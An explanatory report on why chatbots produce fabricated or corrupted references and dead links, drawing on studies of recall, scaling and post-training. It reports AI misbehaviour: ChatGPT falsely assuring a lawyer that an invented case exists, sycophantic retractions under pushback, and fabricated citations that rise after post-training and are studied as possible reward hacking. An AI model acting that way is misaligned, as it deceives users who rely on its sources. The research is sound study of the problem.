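# Fabricated citations and broken links from chatbots, and how user complaints change what models offer

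## What fabricated citations and broken links are

Chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best known. When a user asks a chatbot for sources, it usually supplies them in correct bibliographic form, but some of the sources do not exist and some of the web addresses do not work. Researchers call any false output a *hallucination*. Bad references are a narrow category of hallucination that is unusually easy to study, because anyone can look a reference up.

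Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, examined one such reference. The two fertility researchers had ChatGPT-4 write a review article on preserving fertility in men and boys, and asked it for five references per section. For the introduction, it supplied "Hormone-based fertility preservation for boys: the role of the testis and potential alternatives", by Shetty, Meistrich and Lipshultz. The entry listed the journal *Pediatric Blood & Cancer*, a volume, an issue, a page range and a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that publishers register for an article). The journal is real and the three researchers work in this field, but no article with that title exists. The DOI opens a different article on fertility preservation by other people, so a reader who clicked and skimmed would find roughly the right subject. Safrai and Orwig thought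 the entry could mislead even a specialist.

### How a language model writes a reference

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare surname or a long number splits into several. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes how the model receives a prompt, calculates what is most likely to come next, and produces it. The program then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Most chatbots choose among the likely tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, as Safrai and Orwig saw when they repeated a prompt.

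A model generates a reference one token at a time, as it does any other text. If a user asks for literature on fertility in boys, the model is likely to produce surnames and initials from that field, then a title made of words common in the field's titles, then a journal and some numbers. It doesn't check a library catalogue as it does this, so whether the reference matches a real paper depends on what the model retained about that paper from training.

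Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token over an enormous body of text, which produces a *base model*. A base model only continues text, so if it is given the first half of a bibliography, it will write a plausible second half. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. OpenAI describes it as the step that brings human choices into the model and makes it safer and more usable. Developers do this with example answers, comparisons in which people mark the better of two answers, and rewards for answers that meet some standard. Often they also train a *reward model*, a separate model that learns to score answers from human judgments or users' reactions. Developers can use ratings and complaints from users in post-training.

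Everything so far concerns *recall from memory*, where the model produces a reference from what it learned in training. When a chatbot searches the web, the program sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input, so the model can copy a title or an address from them. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which lists fabricated citations among the product's known errors, says that answers rest on training without search and can cite live web pages with it. RPI Library's *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, advice for students at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, attributes the invented citations of 2022 to 2024 to the lack of search. It also warns that errors remain with search, because the search engine may be out of date, some sites block it, and the model may summarize a page wrongly. A chatbot can also answer without using the search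 available to it, so OpenAI advises users to check the answer for web sources.

### The kinds of error

A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist. The Shetty entry is one, even though its authors and journal are real and its DOI works.

A *corrupted reference* cites a real work but gets some of the details wrong. Safrai and Orwig found one in the same review article. It cited a guide to cross-border fertility care from ESHRE, a European professional society, with the right title, journal and first two authors. The four other names it listed belong to people who have written relevant papers, including other ESHRE guidelines, but had no part in this one. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in much newer models. When a reference identified a real paper but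 misstated its authors, the first author was typically correct and the remaining coauthors were invented. Some other references in their sample paired a real title with another paper's identifier. For example, a study of fatty tissue and the heart was listed with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Corruption does less damage than fabrication because a search for the title still finds the work, but a wrong identifier can lead readers to the wrong paper.

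Researchers draw the line between the two in different places. Topaz and colleagues searched for each title in four bibliographic indexes and classed the reference as fabricated if no paper matched. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, accepted a work as real only if both title and authors matched or nearly matched. A reference with a real title but entirely false authors could therefore count as real in the first study but not in the second.

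Headline counts of fabricated citations can also include corrupted references. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 "fabricated citations" that the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged 66 to be complete inventions, including one attributed to "John Smith and Jane Doe", and 27 to be blends of real and false details. One of the 27 is a corrupted reference in this report's terms, because it cites a real paper on testing the reasoning of language models but leaves out two authors, adds one who was not involved, and names the wrong conference.

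A reference can also mislead when all its details are correct but the *real work does not support the claim*. Judge P. Kevin Castel described an example in *Mata v. Avianca*, his 2023 ruling on lawyers who had filed ChatGPT's output in a New York federal court. One invented court opinion cited a real case, *In re Rimstat*, by its correct name and citation, in an argument about how bankruptcy suspends legal deadlines. The real *Rimstat* decision concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss that suspension. Checking that a work exists will not catch this kind of error, so somebody has to read it.

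A *non-resolving link* is a web address that returns an error or fails to connect. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) divide these links into two groups. A *stale link* points to a page that once existed but is now gone, which also happens to links that people write. It suggests that the system did search, using an index that was partly out of date. An *invented link* is one with no sign that its page ever existed, which Rao and colleagues infer when a large public archive of old web pages holds no copy. This suggests that the model composed the address itself. Even in products with search, Rao and colleagues found that 3 to 13 percent of all links were invented.

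Whether a link works is weak evidence of whether the reference is real. The Shetty entry is fabricated but has a working identifier, and a real paper can be cited with a broken link. A reader who checks only the link will accept the Shetty entry and may reject the real paper.

A model can also *decline*, which here means stating that it cannot supply a reliable reference. Topaz and colleagues record this as a separate outcome and consider it appropriate when the model has nothing to base a citation on. Declining complicates every comparison of error rates, since a model that often declines has fewer chances to be wrong.

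### Early measurements

Researchers began counting fabricated citations within months of ChatGPT's release. In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the free and paid models behind ChatGPT, each write short papers on 42 topics. These were topics that first-year college students write about, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers cited 636 works, and Walters and Wilder searched for each one in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' sites. If an article seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared.

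They found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited were fabricated, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Substantive errors, most often a wrong year, volume or page number, appeared in 43% of GPT-3.5's citations to real works and 24% of GPT-4's. Only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's citations were therefore both real and correct, compared with a little over 60% of GPT-4's. Of the fabricated articles, 98% named a real journal. Both models did worst on book chapters, 70% of which were fabricated. More than half of GPT-3.5's fabricated chapters were attributed to books that did not exist either. One GPT-3.5 paper included a note that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources.

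Safrai and Orwig later reported similar figures for GPT-4, though from only 25 references. Four were fabricated, twelve had a correct title but other details wrong, and nine were fully accurate.

Results were worse for specialist questions. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, put 160 questions from agricultural scientists and growers to GPT-3.5 and asked for evidence. Of the 450 references it gave, 385 (86%) did not exist. The references again looked plausible, and their journal, volume, issue and year often agreed with one another. The page numbers fell inside the right issue but frequently started or stopped in the middle of another article. Most of the references that did exist were to Wikipedia pages, whose titles follow a standard form and are easy to guess. The web addresses mostly had the correct domain and a realistic format, but only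 34 existed. Even the real sources often did not support what ChatGPT attributed to them.

GPT-3.5 produced both the 55% and the 86%. The gap is most likely due to the narrower subject, although the prompts and the mix of sources differed too. Walters and Wilder collected six even earlier studies, with rates from 17% to 94%, and the 94% comes from a sample of 18 citations. None of these numbers applies to chatbots in general, and they are now mainly of historical interest, but rates still vary widely. Topaz and colleagues found figures between 10% and 98% across 26 models working from memory.

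In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and for standing by those decisions after the court questioned them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. By May 17, 2026, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on AI-invented material, had recorded 1,455 cases. In scientific publishing, the rate of fabricated references is low so far. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, about one in 24,000. Chatbots may not account for all of them, since the auditors name paper mills and deliberate misconduct as other possible sources.

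### Where a complaint can act

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research in *Mata*, eventually asked ChatGPT whether one of the invented cases was real. ChatGPT answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two legal databases. The same year, the journal publisher Eysenbach also received fabricated references when he interviewed ChatGPT, but he reported that it admitted its mistakes when he challenged it (*The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

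*Pushback* is a user's objection to an answer, whether or not the objection is correct. A model's admission of error after pushback is therefore weak evidence that it has detected one. The admission may reflect *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model will withdraw a correct reference as readily as a false one.

A complaint about a bad reference can change what a chatbot produces by four routes:

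- The complaint joins the text of the conversation, so it influences every token that follows there, while the model itself stays the same.
- The chatbot may save a note about the complaint, or the user may write a standing instruction, and the program then adds that text to the user's later conversations.
- The developer may train later models on feedback from many users; OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists what users, trainers and researchers provide as one of three main sources of information for its models.
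- The developer may change the product around the model, for instance by adding a link checker or by turning search on by default, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT.

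## How a model recalls a reference or invents one

When a chatbot cites a work from memory, whether the reference is real depends largely on how often the work appeared in the model's pre-training data. If thousands of later papers cite a work, the model reproduces its reference almost word for word. For a rarely cited work, the model has learned what references in the field generally look like but little about that one, so it fills in the rest with likely words. Next-token prediction uses the same calculation to recall details and to invent them, and many references contain both.

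### Why a model has to memorize bibliographic details

A model can work out some details of a reference from general patterns. If a paper is about mosquito nets, a journal of tropical medicine is a good guess, but nothing about the subject points to the page numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) illustrates this kind of fact with an organization's founding year. General knowledge may narrow it to a span of about 500 years. Picking the exact year then takes about nine more bits of information, since nine yes-or-no answers distinguish 512 possibilities. General patterns in language don't supply those bits, so the model has to store them separately for each organization. Volume numbers, page ranges and DOIs are much the same.

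Models recall facts best when those facts appear often in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appeared in that text strongly predicted recall across languages. The pattern appeared early in training and grew stronger. Larger models also need less repetition. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) tested models on 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each fact was. As models grew, the minimum popularity at which they answered 60% of questions correctly fell steadily.

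How often a fact appears in training doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) learned and forgot during training. Results differed even among facts that appeared about equally often, possibly because of when they first appeared.

### Measuring recall across models and topics

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and topic frequency in one formula for the recall of scholarly references. They asked 38 models the same question, requesting ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics formed six groups, each running from broad to narrow. The education group went from education through girls' education and school dropout to preventing school dropout in rural areas. As a proxy for how much training text covered each topic,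 they counted the matching works in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature. Energy had 8.6 million works and rural dropout prevention had 32. The models returned 8,913 references out of the 9,120 requested.

SourceVerify, an automated checking service, looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Matching fields raise a reference's score, and contradictory ones lower it. The scoring is strict enough that a reference to a real paper with the right title and authors, but the wrong year and journal and no identifier, scores 0.2 out of 1. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of how relevant the reference was to the topic, and called the product *quality*. A quality of 0.35 therefore does not mean that 35% of the references are real.

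Smith co-founded SourceVerify, which is a conflict of interest. The other four authors tested the service against human judgments and left out Smith's ratings. In 301 ratings, SourceVerify never passed a fabricated reference as real. It disagreed with the reviewers 17 times, each time because it failed to confirm a real paper that was cited with at least one wrong detail.

For the formula, Smith and colleagues used 16 models that apply all their parameters to every token. These came from four families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, and Mistral) and had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The best fit was:

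quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀ P + 0.46·log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The paper does not state the unit of P, but it must be billions, because a raw count would put every model's quality close to 1.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works. The logarithms are 1.845 and 4, so the sum in the brackets is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, and σ(−0.62) is about 0.35. The same calculation for other sizes and topics gives these values:

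| Parameters | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

By these coefficients, a model must be about twice as large to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth as many works. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, while one with 405 billion reaches it on topics with about 800.

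These are averages, and individual models differ widely from them. Size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and size and topic together explain 60%. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 over the 24 topics and Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05, although both have 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, lower than the older Llama 3.1 70B at 0.61. Differences in training data and post-training probably account for much of this variation. Letting a model reason before it answered did not reliably help. Among the Qwen3 models, reasoning raised quality at 8 billion parameters but lowered it at 14 billion and 32 billion.

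The data are also observational. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text of any model they tested, and larger models may differ from smaller ones in training as well as size. The count of works is an imperfect stand-in for frequency, since a large literature repeats its central facts more often but also contains more facts to learn. To show that frequency causes recall, researchers would have to train models on text in which they deliberately varied the frequency. Still, quality tended to rise with the size of the literature in 37 of the 38 models, including those outside the four families. All the requests were in English and used one prompt, so the coefficients may well differ for other languages and prompts.

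### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the formula with an idea from research on how neural networks work internally. A network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A space with N dimensions has room for only N directions at right angles. A language model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them along directions that partly overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of the others. The strength of the retrieved concept is the signal, and whatever comes from the others is interference.

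Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. On this account, a model recalls a concept when its signal is stronger than this background overlap. Repetition in training strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less background overlap because it has more dimensions. A famous paper therefore stands out even in a small model, but a model may have to be very large to recall an obscure one.

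The formula then takes a few more assumptions. Word and concept frequencies in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k^a. Smith and colleagues estimated a at about 1.23 from the 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex. They assume that signal strength is a power of frequency, that the number of usable dimensions is a power of P, and that a concept's frequency is a power of S. A model then recalls the concepts on a topic in order of frequency, down to some rank at which the signal sinks into the background. The share it recalls is

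Q = C·P^m·S^n

where C, m and n are constants. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, m·log P + n·log S plus a constant, which has the same form as the expression in the brackets. Q would exceed 1 for a large enough model, so Smith and colleagues put the sum through the logistic function to keep it in range.

They chose that function for convenience rather than deriving it. Their data can't test the three power laws separately, and they present their explanation as one that fits the results, without ruling out others. The formula could still be a useful description even if the explanation is wrong.

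If the account is roughly right, it limits what a user can get by asking again, because neither the model's size nor its training text changes during a conversation. A second request may produce a reference that the model stored but omitted the first time, but it can't recover one that the model never stored well enough to recall.

### From templates to real papers

At the bottom of the curve, models hardly recall references and repeat a template instead. Smith and colleagues could verify 22 of the 215 references produced by Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they tested. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" turned up in all 24 topics. The model is probably filling in a common surname rather than trying to recall a particular researcher.

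In the middle of the curve, the model often refers to a real paper but gets some of its details wrong. As models grow, the share of correct references gradually rises, and the shares of corrupted and invented ones fall. Within the Llama 3.1 family, SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter model and could not verify 42%. The shares were 63% and 18% for the 70-billion model, and 72% and 13% for the 405-billion base model. The remaining references fell in between. The quality score is also hardest to interpret in the middle of the curve, because a middling score can mean either a real paper with some wrong details or an invented one that happens to share a few details with a real paper.

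Improvement levels off among the highest-scoring models. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Their sizes are secret, so Smith and colleagues could not place them on the curve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, which suggests that the others had not reached a fixed limit. A model with a high average can still do poorly on narrow topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

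A similar gap appears between more- and less-studied subjects within one field. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment by Linardon and others on mental health literature, in which fabrication rates were 6% for major depression but 28% to 29% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

### Famous papers come back first

If repetition drives recall, small models should recall mainly famous papers, and larger models should also recall less famous ones. Smith and colleagues tested this by looking up citation counts in OpenAlex for references that SourceVerify had confirmed as real. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model and 589 for Hermes, a further-trained version of it. Across the ten models with enough confirmed references, the median fell as model size rose. The actual medians are probably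 somewhat lower, because about a tenth of the references had no confident match in OpenAlex, and those were mostly obscure works.

Even large commercial models lean strongly toward famous papers. Algaba and colleagues, whose work Rao and colleagues summarize, had GPT-4o suggest 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the 10% most cited papers in their field. Some of this may reflect selection, since standard works are reasonable answers to a request for literature. But selection alone would not explain why the less famous suggestions so often turn out to be false.

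In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 were fabricated. For the papers that existed, Niimi measured how closely the generated reference resembled the true record. Resemblance rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75.

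Niimi identified two citation thresholds. Recall began to improve quickly at around 90 citations, the midpoint of a fitted curve. From about 1,250 citations upward, GPT-4.1 reproduced many records nearly word for word, including all twelve author names on a well-known image recognition paper. Niimi set this second threshold at the citation count of the least cited paper in the cluster of near-perfect records. Both thresholds are rough estimates because they are based on 100 references from one model in one discipline, and the model can still get papers above the second threshold wrong.

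A model needs more repetition to recall some parts of a reference than others. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts. Coauthors and journal names became reliable only above roughly 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained erratic even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and lead authors in articles, blogs and discussions, whereas page numbers appear almost only in reference lists. This would also explain why Topaz and colleagues found references with the right first author and invented coauthors.

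The accuracy of the year, however, had no relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates when a topic was active and picks a year from that period. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for recent papers and contained a sample record dated 2023. All four of the faulty references that Niimi discusses in detail are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

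### Putting the parts together

Niimi also traced an invented reference back to its likely sources. Asked for papers on RFM analysis, a method of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 gave "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Chitturi and Raghunathan are the surnames of two real coauthors on a 2007 marketing paper, but the model got both their initials wrong. The first four words of the title match a real 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", but the model finished the title with a more ordinary phrase. The journal is also real, but the volume and page numbers don't match either paper.

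Token-by-token generation makes such mixtures likely. Each part looks right by itself, and only the combination is false. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports the same pattern in other fabricated references, including surnames from the right field in new combinations, real venues paired with titles they never published, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

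Once an error is in the text, the model bases the following tokens on it. Spennemann (2023), in *What has ChatGPT read?*, found an example among the archaeology references that ChatGPT gave him. It cited a real article, "Reckoning with ruins" by DeSilvey and Edensor, with the year 2012 instead of 2013. It also gave the wrong volume, the one the journal had published in 2012. The model may have generated that volume because it matched the wrong year, so a reader can't take agreement between the details as a sign that they are correct.

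ChatGPT could also build different false references from the same real title. Spennemann found that ChatGPT had listed *The Annales School and Archaeology*, a book that John Bintliff worked on, as a chapter in a volume of conference proceedings on Roman archaeology, and in another answer as a chapter in a different collection. Both collections exist, but neither contains such a chapter. ChatGPT also cited volume 7 of a journal of Pacific studies that had stopped publishing after volume 5.

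All the genuine references in Spennemann's sample also appeared on Wikipedia or one of its sister sites. He took this as strong evidence that ChatGPT had learned at least some of them there. But Wikipedia tends to cite well-known works, which appear in many other places too, so the finding could equally reflect the general tendency of models to recall references better when they appear more often in the training data.

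A model can mix up even very famous papers when they resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014, and "Generative adversarial networks" appeared in 2020 with the same lead author. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi a reference with most of the right authors and the 2020 paper's journal, but with the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi thinks the model merged these papers with surveys of the same subject. The real paper behind the reference has more than 19,000 citations, so by citation count alone it should have been likely to be recalled correctly.

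A few false references may already have been in the training text. One NeurIPS 2025 paper cites a nonexistent article on estimating depth in images. Ansari traced the citation to the reference list in the first version of another paper, and later versions of that paper corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false entry and reproduced it. The only evidence is one matching citation, which a person could also have copied from the earlier paper. If Ansari is right, a model can recall a reference accurately and still cite a work that does not exist.

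### How a model composes a web address

Web addresses combine familiar and unfamiliar parts. The beginning, such as the domain of a large publisher or government agency, recurs in thousands of addresses, so a model learns it easily. The next part often names a section of the site and is also fairly common. The last part identifies a single page, often with a number or words from its title, and may have appeared only a few times in the training text. A model that composes an address from memory is therefore likely to get the beginning right and guess the end.

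This fits the realistic but mostly dead addresses that ChatGPT gave Zuccon and colleagues. For sites such as the US Department of Agriculture's, even the first part of the path was mostly correct. Wikipedia was the main exception to the dead addresses, because a model that guesses an article's title can work out the whole address from it.

Code-writing models make the same kind of error. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the software packages that such models recommended for programs in the language Go. Programmers host many of these packages on GitHub, and the models had learned to give GitHub addresses. But more than half of these addresses were false, because the models had invented the repository name, which identifies the project.

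DOIs have a similar structure, with a prefix that a publisher uses for many articles and an ending that identifies one of them. An invented ending may lead nowhere or happen to open another article, as the DOI in the Shetty entry did.

A model can invent a web address even when it has search results to copy from. Rao and colleagues suspect that systems that read many pages before writing a long report sometimes blend the patterns of several real addresses into one that never existed. They could not confirm this because the companies do not disclose how their products pass addresses from the search results to the final text.

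## Why models supply a reference instead of declining

Weak recall explains why a reference from memory comes out wrong, but the model could instead answer that it has no reliable reference. How developers test and reward their models may partly explain why it gives one anyway.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, an unsure student should always guess. Most tests that developers use to compare models award points this way, so "I don't know" scores no better than an error. A developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests will probably get one that guesses.

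Suppose a test asks two models for the same 100 references. Both models can recall 60 of them. For the other 40, one model declines, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. Their scores depend on what the test does about errors:

| Points for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| −1 | 60 | 28 |

Without a penalty for errors, the guessing model wins by four points despite its 36 false references. With a penalty of one point per error, it loses by 32. More generally, if a guess has probability p of being right and an error loses c points, the guess adds p − (1 − p)·c points on average. Guessing raises the average score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. The chance must be above 50% with a one-point penalty and above 75% with a three-point penalty.

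Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main tests are scored, and they doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much. The older tests dominate the public rankings, and on all of them a model that always guesses would still beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

Telling a model to answer only when it is sure may have little effect. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and told to respond only if it knew. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were also asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is in effect a request for a reference. They gave three different titles and three different universities, and none had the right title or year.

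Guesses like these begin in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof uses an imaginary list in which half the entries are true statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model sorts the list by calling a statement valid if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Its error rate when it generates text then satisfies

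error rate ≥ 2·m − |V|/|E| − δ

where m is the share of the list that the model sorts wrongly and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies, and it is usually small after pre-training.

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If nothing in the training text helps the model tell the right date from the others, m is close to one half and almost every birthday the model states will be wrong. Page numbers and DOIs are similarly arbitrary. A simpler form of the result for such facts is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives nonexistent article titles as an example of the problem.

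A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so post-training could in principle remove many errors by teaching models to decline. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that incentives explain why guessing persists, but they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare how often those models guessed.

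The incentive to guess may be even stronger for references than on an exam. An exam has an answer key, so a wrong answer gets no credit. But if the person or program grading a chatbot's answer doesn't look up the sources, a fabricated reference can get as much credit as a real one, so guessing can score better than declining even when the guess is almost certainly wrong.

### Testing the effect of a request for citations

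Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that post-training has had this effect. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is for answers to be well sourced, and the stand-in is whether they look well sourced. Naboulsi published his predictions and methods before querying any model.

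Naboulsi put together 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned obscure ones, and 100 concerned works that did not exist and so had no correct reference. The well-known academic papers had at least 1,000 citations and the obscure ones had between 2 and 49. To make sure the invented works did not exist, he searched four databases and discarded any invented title that resembled a real one.

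The twelve models came from three open-weight families, whose parameters anyone can download. Two families were based on Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion, and the third was based on OLMo 2, with 13 billion. Each family included its base model and three later versions, saved after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and at the end of post-training. Naboulsi could therefore compare each model with its own earlier versions.

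Every model answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone;
- the question with a request for "at least two academic citations" in a standard format;
- the question with a statement that "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation";
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, which did not mention sources.

The models gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricating if it contained at least one fabricated citation. An answer with no citations counted as not fabricating, because it made no false claim about a source. Naboulsi's definition of fabrication also covers some corrupted references, such as a real title listed with another paper's authors.

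The request for citations had opposite effects on the base and post-trained models. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference:

| | Question alone | With a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the questions and between the language models. The raw shares show the same pattern. They fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in base models and rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained ones. The pattern also held separately in law, academic research and medicine.

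A request for citations tends to produce a longer answer, which has more room for references of any kind. The prompt that asked for three paragraphs controls for this. Among post-trained models, it raised the share from 34% for the question alone to about 45%. That is still 28 percentage points below the share with a request for citations, so the request matters beyond its effect on length.

That 28-point figure depends on a correction. Naboulsi had planned to trust every citation that the databases confirmed, but when he checked 20 by hand, he judged 8 to be fabricated. He then had the language model recheck 6,852 of the confirmed citations, and it classed 1,836 as fabricated. Without the correction, the gap is 13 points, which is still above the five-point minimum he had set in advance for concluding that the request for citations, and not just the length, was responsible.

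### Where the rise occurs in post-training

Most of the rise in fabrication came with the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high as in the base models after this stage and 17 times as high after preference training, but did not rise further in the last stage. These odds are the probability that a model fabricates divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a base model fabricated 5% of the time, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise that rate to about 35%, and a seventeenfold increase would raise it to about 47%.

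The models also began to cite much more often at the first stage. Across all four prompts, 5% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 55% after training on examples and 76% after preference training. The Llama families changed similarly.

Rewards alone don't easily explain this timing. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers and no grader rewards it for guessing, so most of the rise can't come directly from a reward for looking well sourced. The people who wrote or selected the examples may still have preferred answers that looked well sourced. A model trained on confident answers with sources may pick up the habit of citing without gaining the knowledge the writer had. Preference training then seems to strengthen the habit.

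To see what a careless grader would favor, Naboulsi built a simple scorer that didn't check whether sources existed. It rated answers on their number of citations, whether the citations followed a standard format, and whether the author and publication names looked plausible. He trained it on answers from the Llama families, then gave it 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, each with one from the base model and one from the finished assistant. It scored the assistant's answer higher in 86% of the pairs.

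Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. The assistant averaged 1.31 per answer and the base model 0.09. The scorer had a preference in only 48 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations. With ties counted as half, it preferred the assistant's answer in 52% of the 904. A grader of this kind would reward a model for citing more, but the results give little reason to think it would also reward more realistic-looking citations. The scorer is also Naboulsi's own construction, so it does not show what the rewards in these models' actual training favored.

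### Reward or instruction-following

Naboulsi's main prediction about post-training failed. He expected that if rewards had taught models to fabricate, the rise during post-training would be steepest for obscure works. He reasoned that weak recall alone should make a model behave similarly on obscure and nonexistent works, because it can't produce the right reference for either. The estimated rate for obscure works did rise from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works and somewhat less steeply for nonexistent ones.

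With twelve models, the experiment had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had predicted, below his minimum of 80%. He added three models, which raised the chance to 83%, and again found no sign of the predicted pattern. If anything, the rise was slightly less steep for obscure works. This counts against the idea that post-training teaches models to fabricate selectively when a real reference is hard to recall. It is weaker evidence against a general reward for citing, because a grader that only counts sources would reward a false one on any question.

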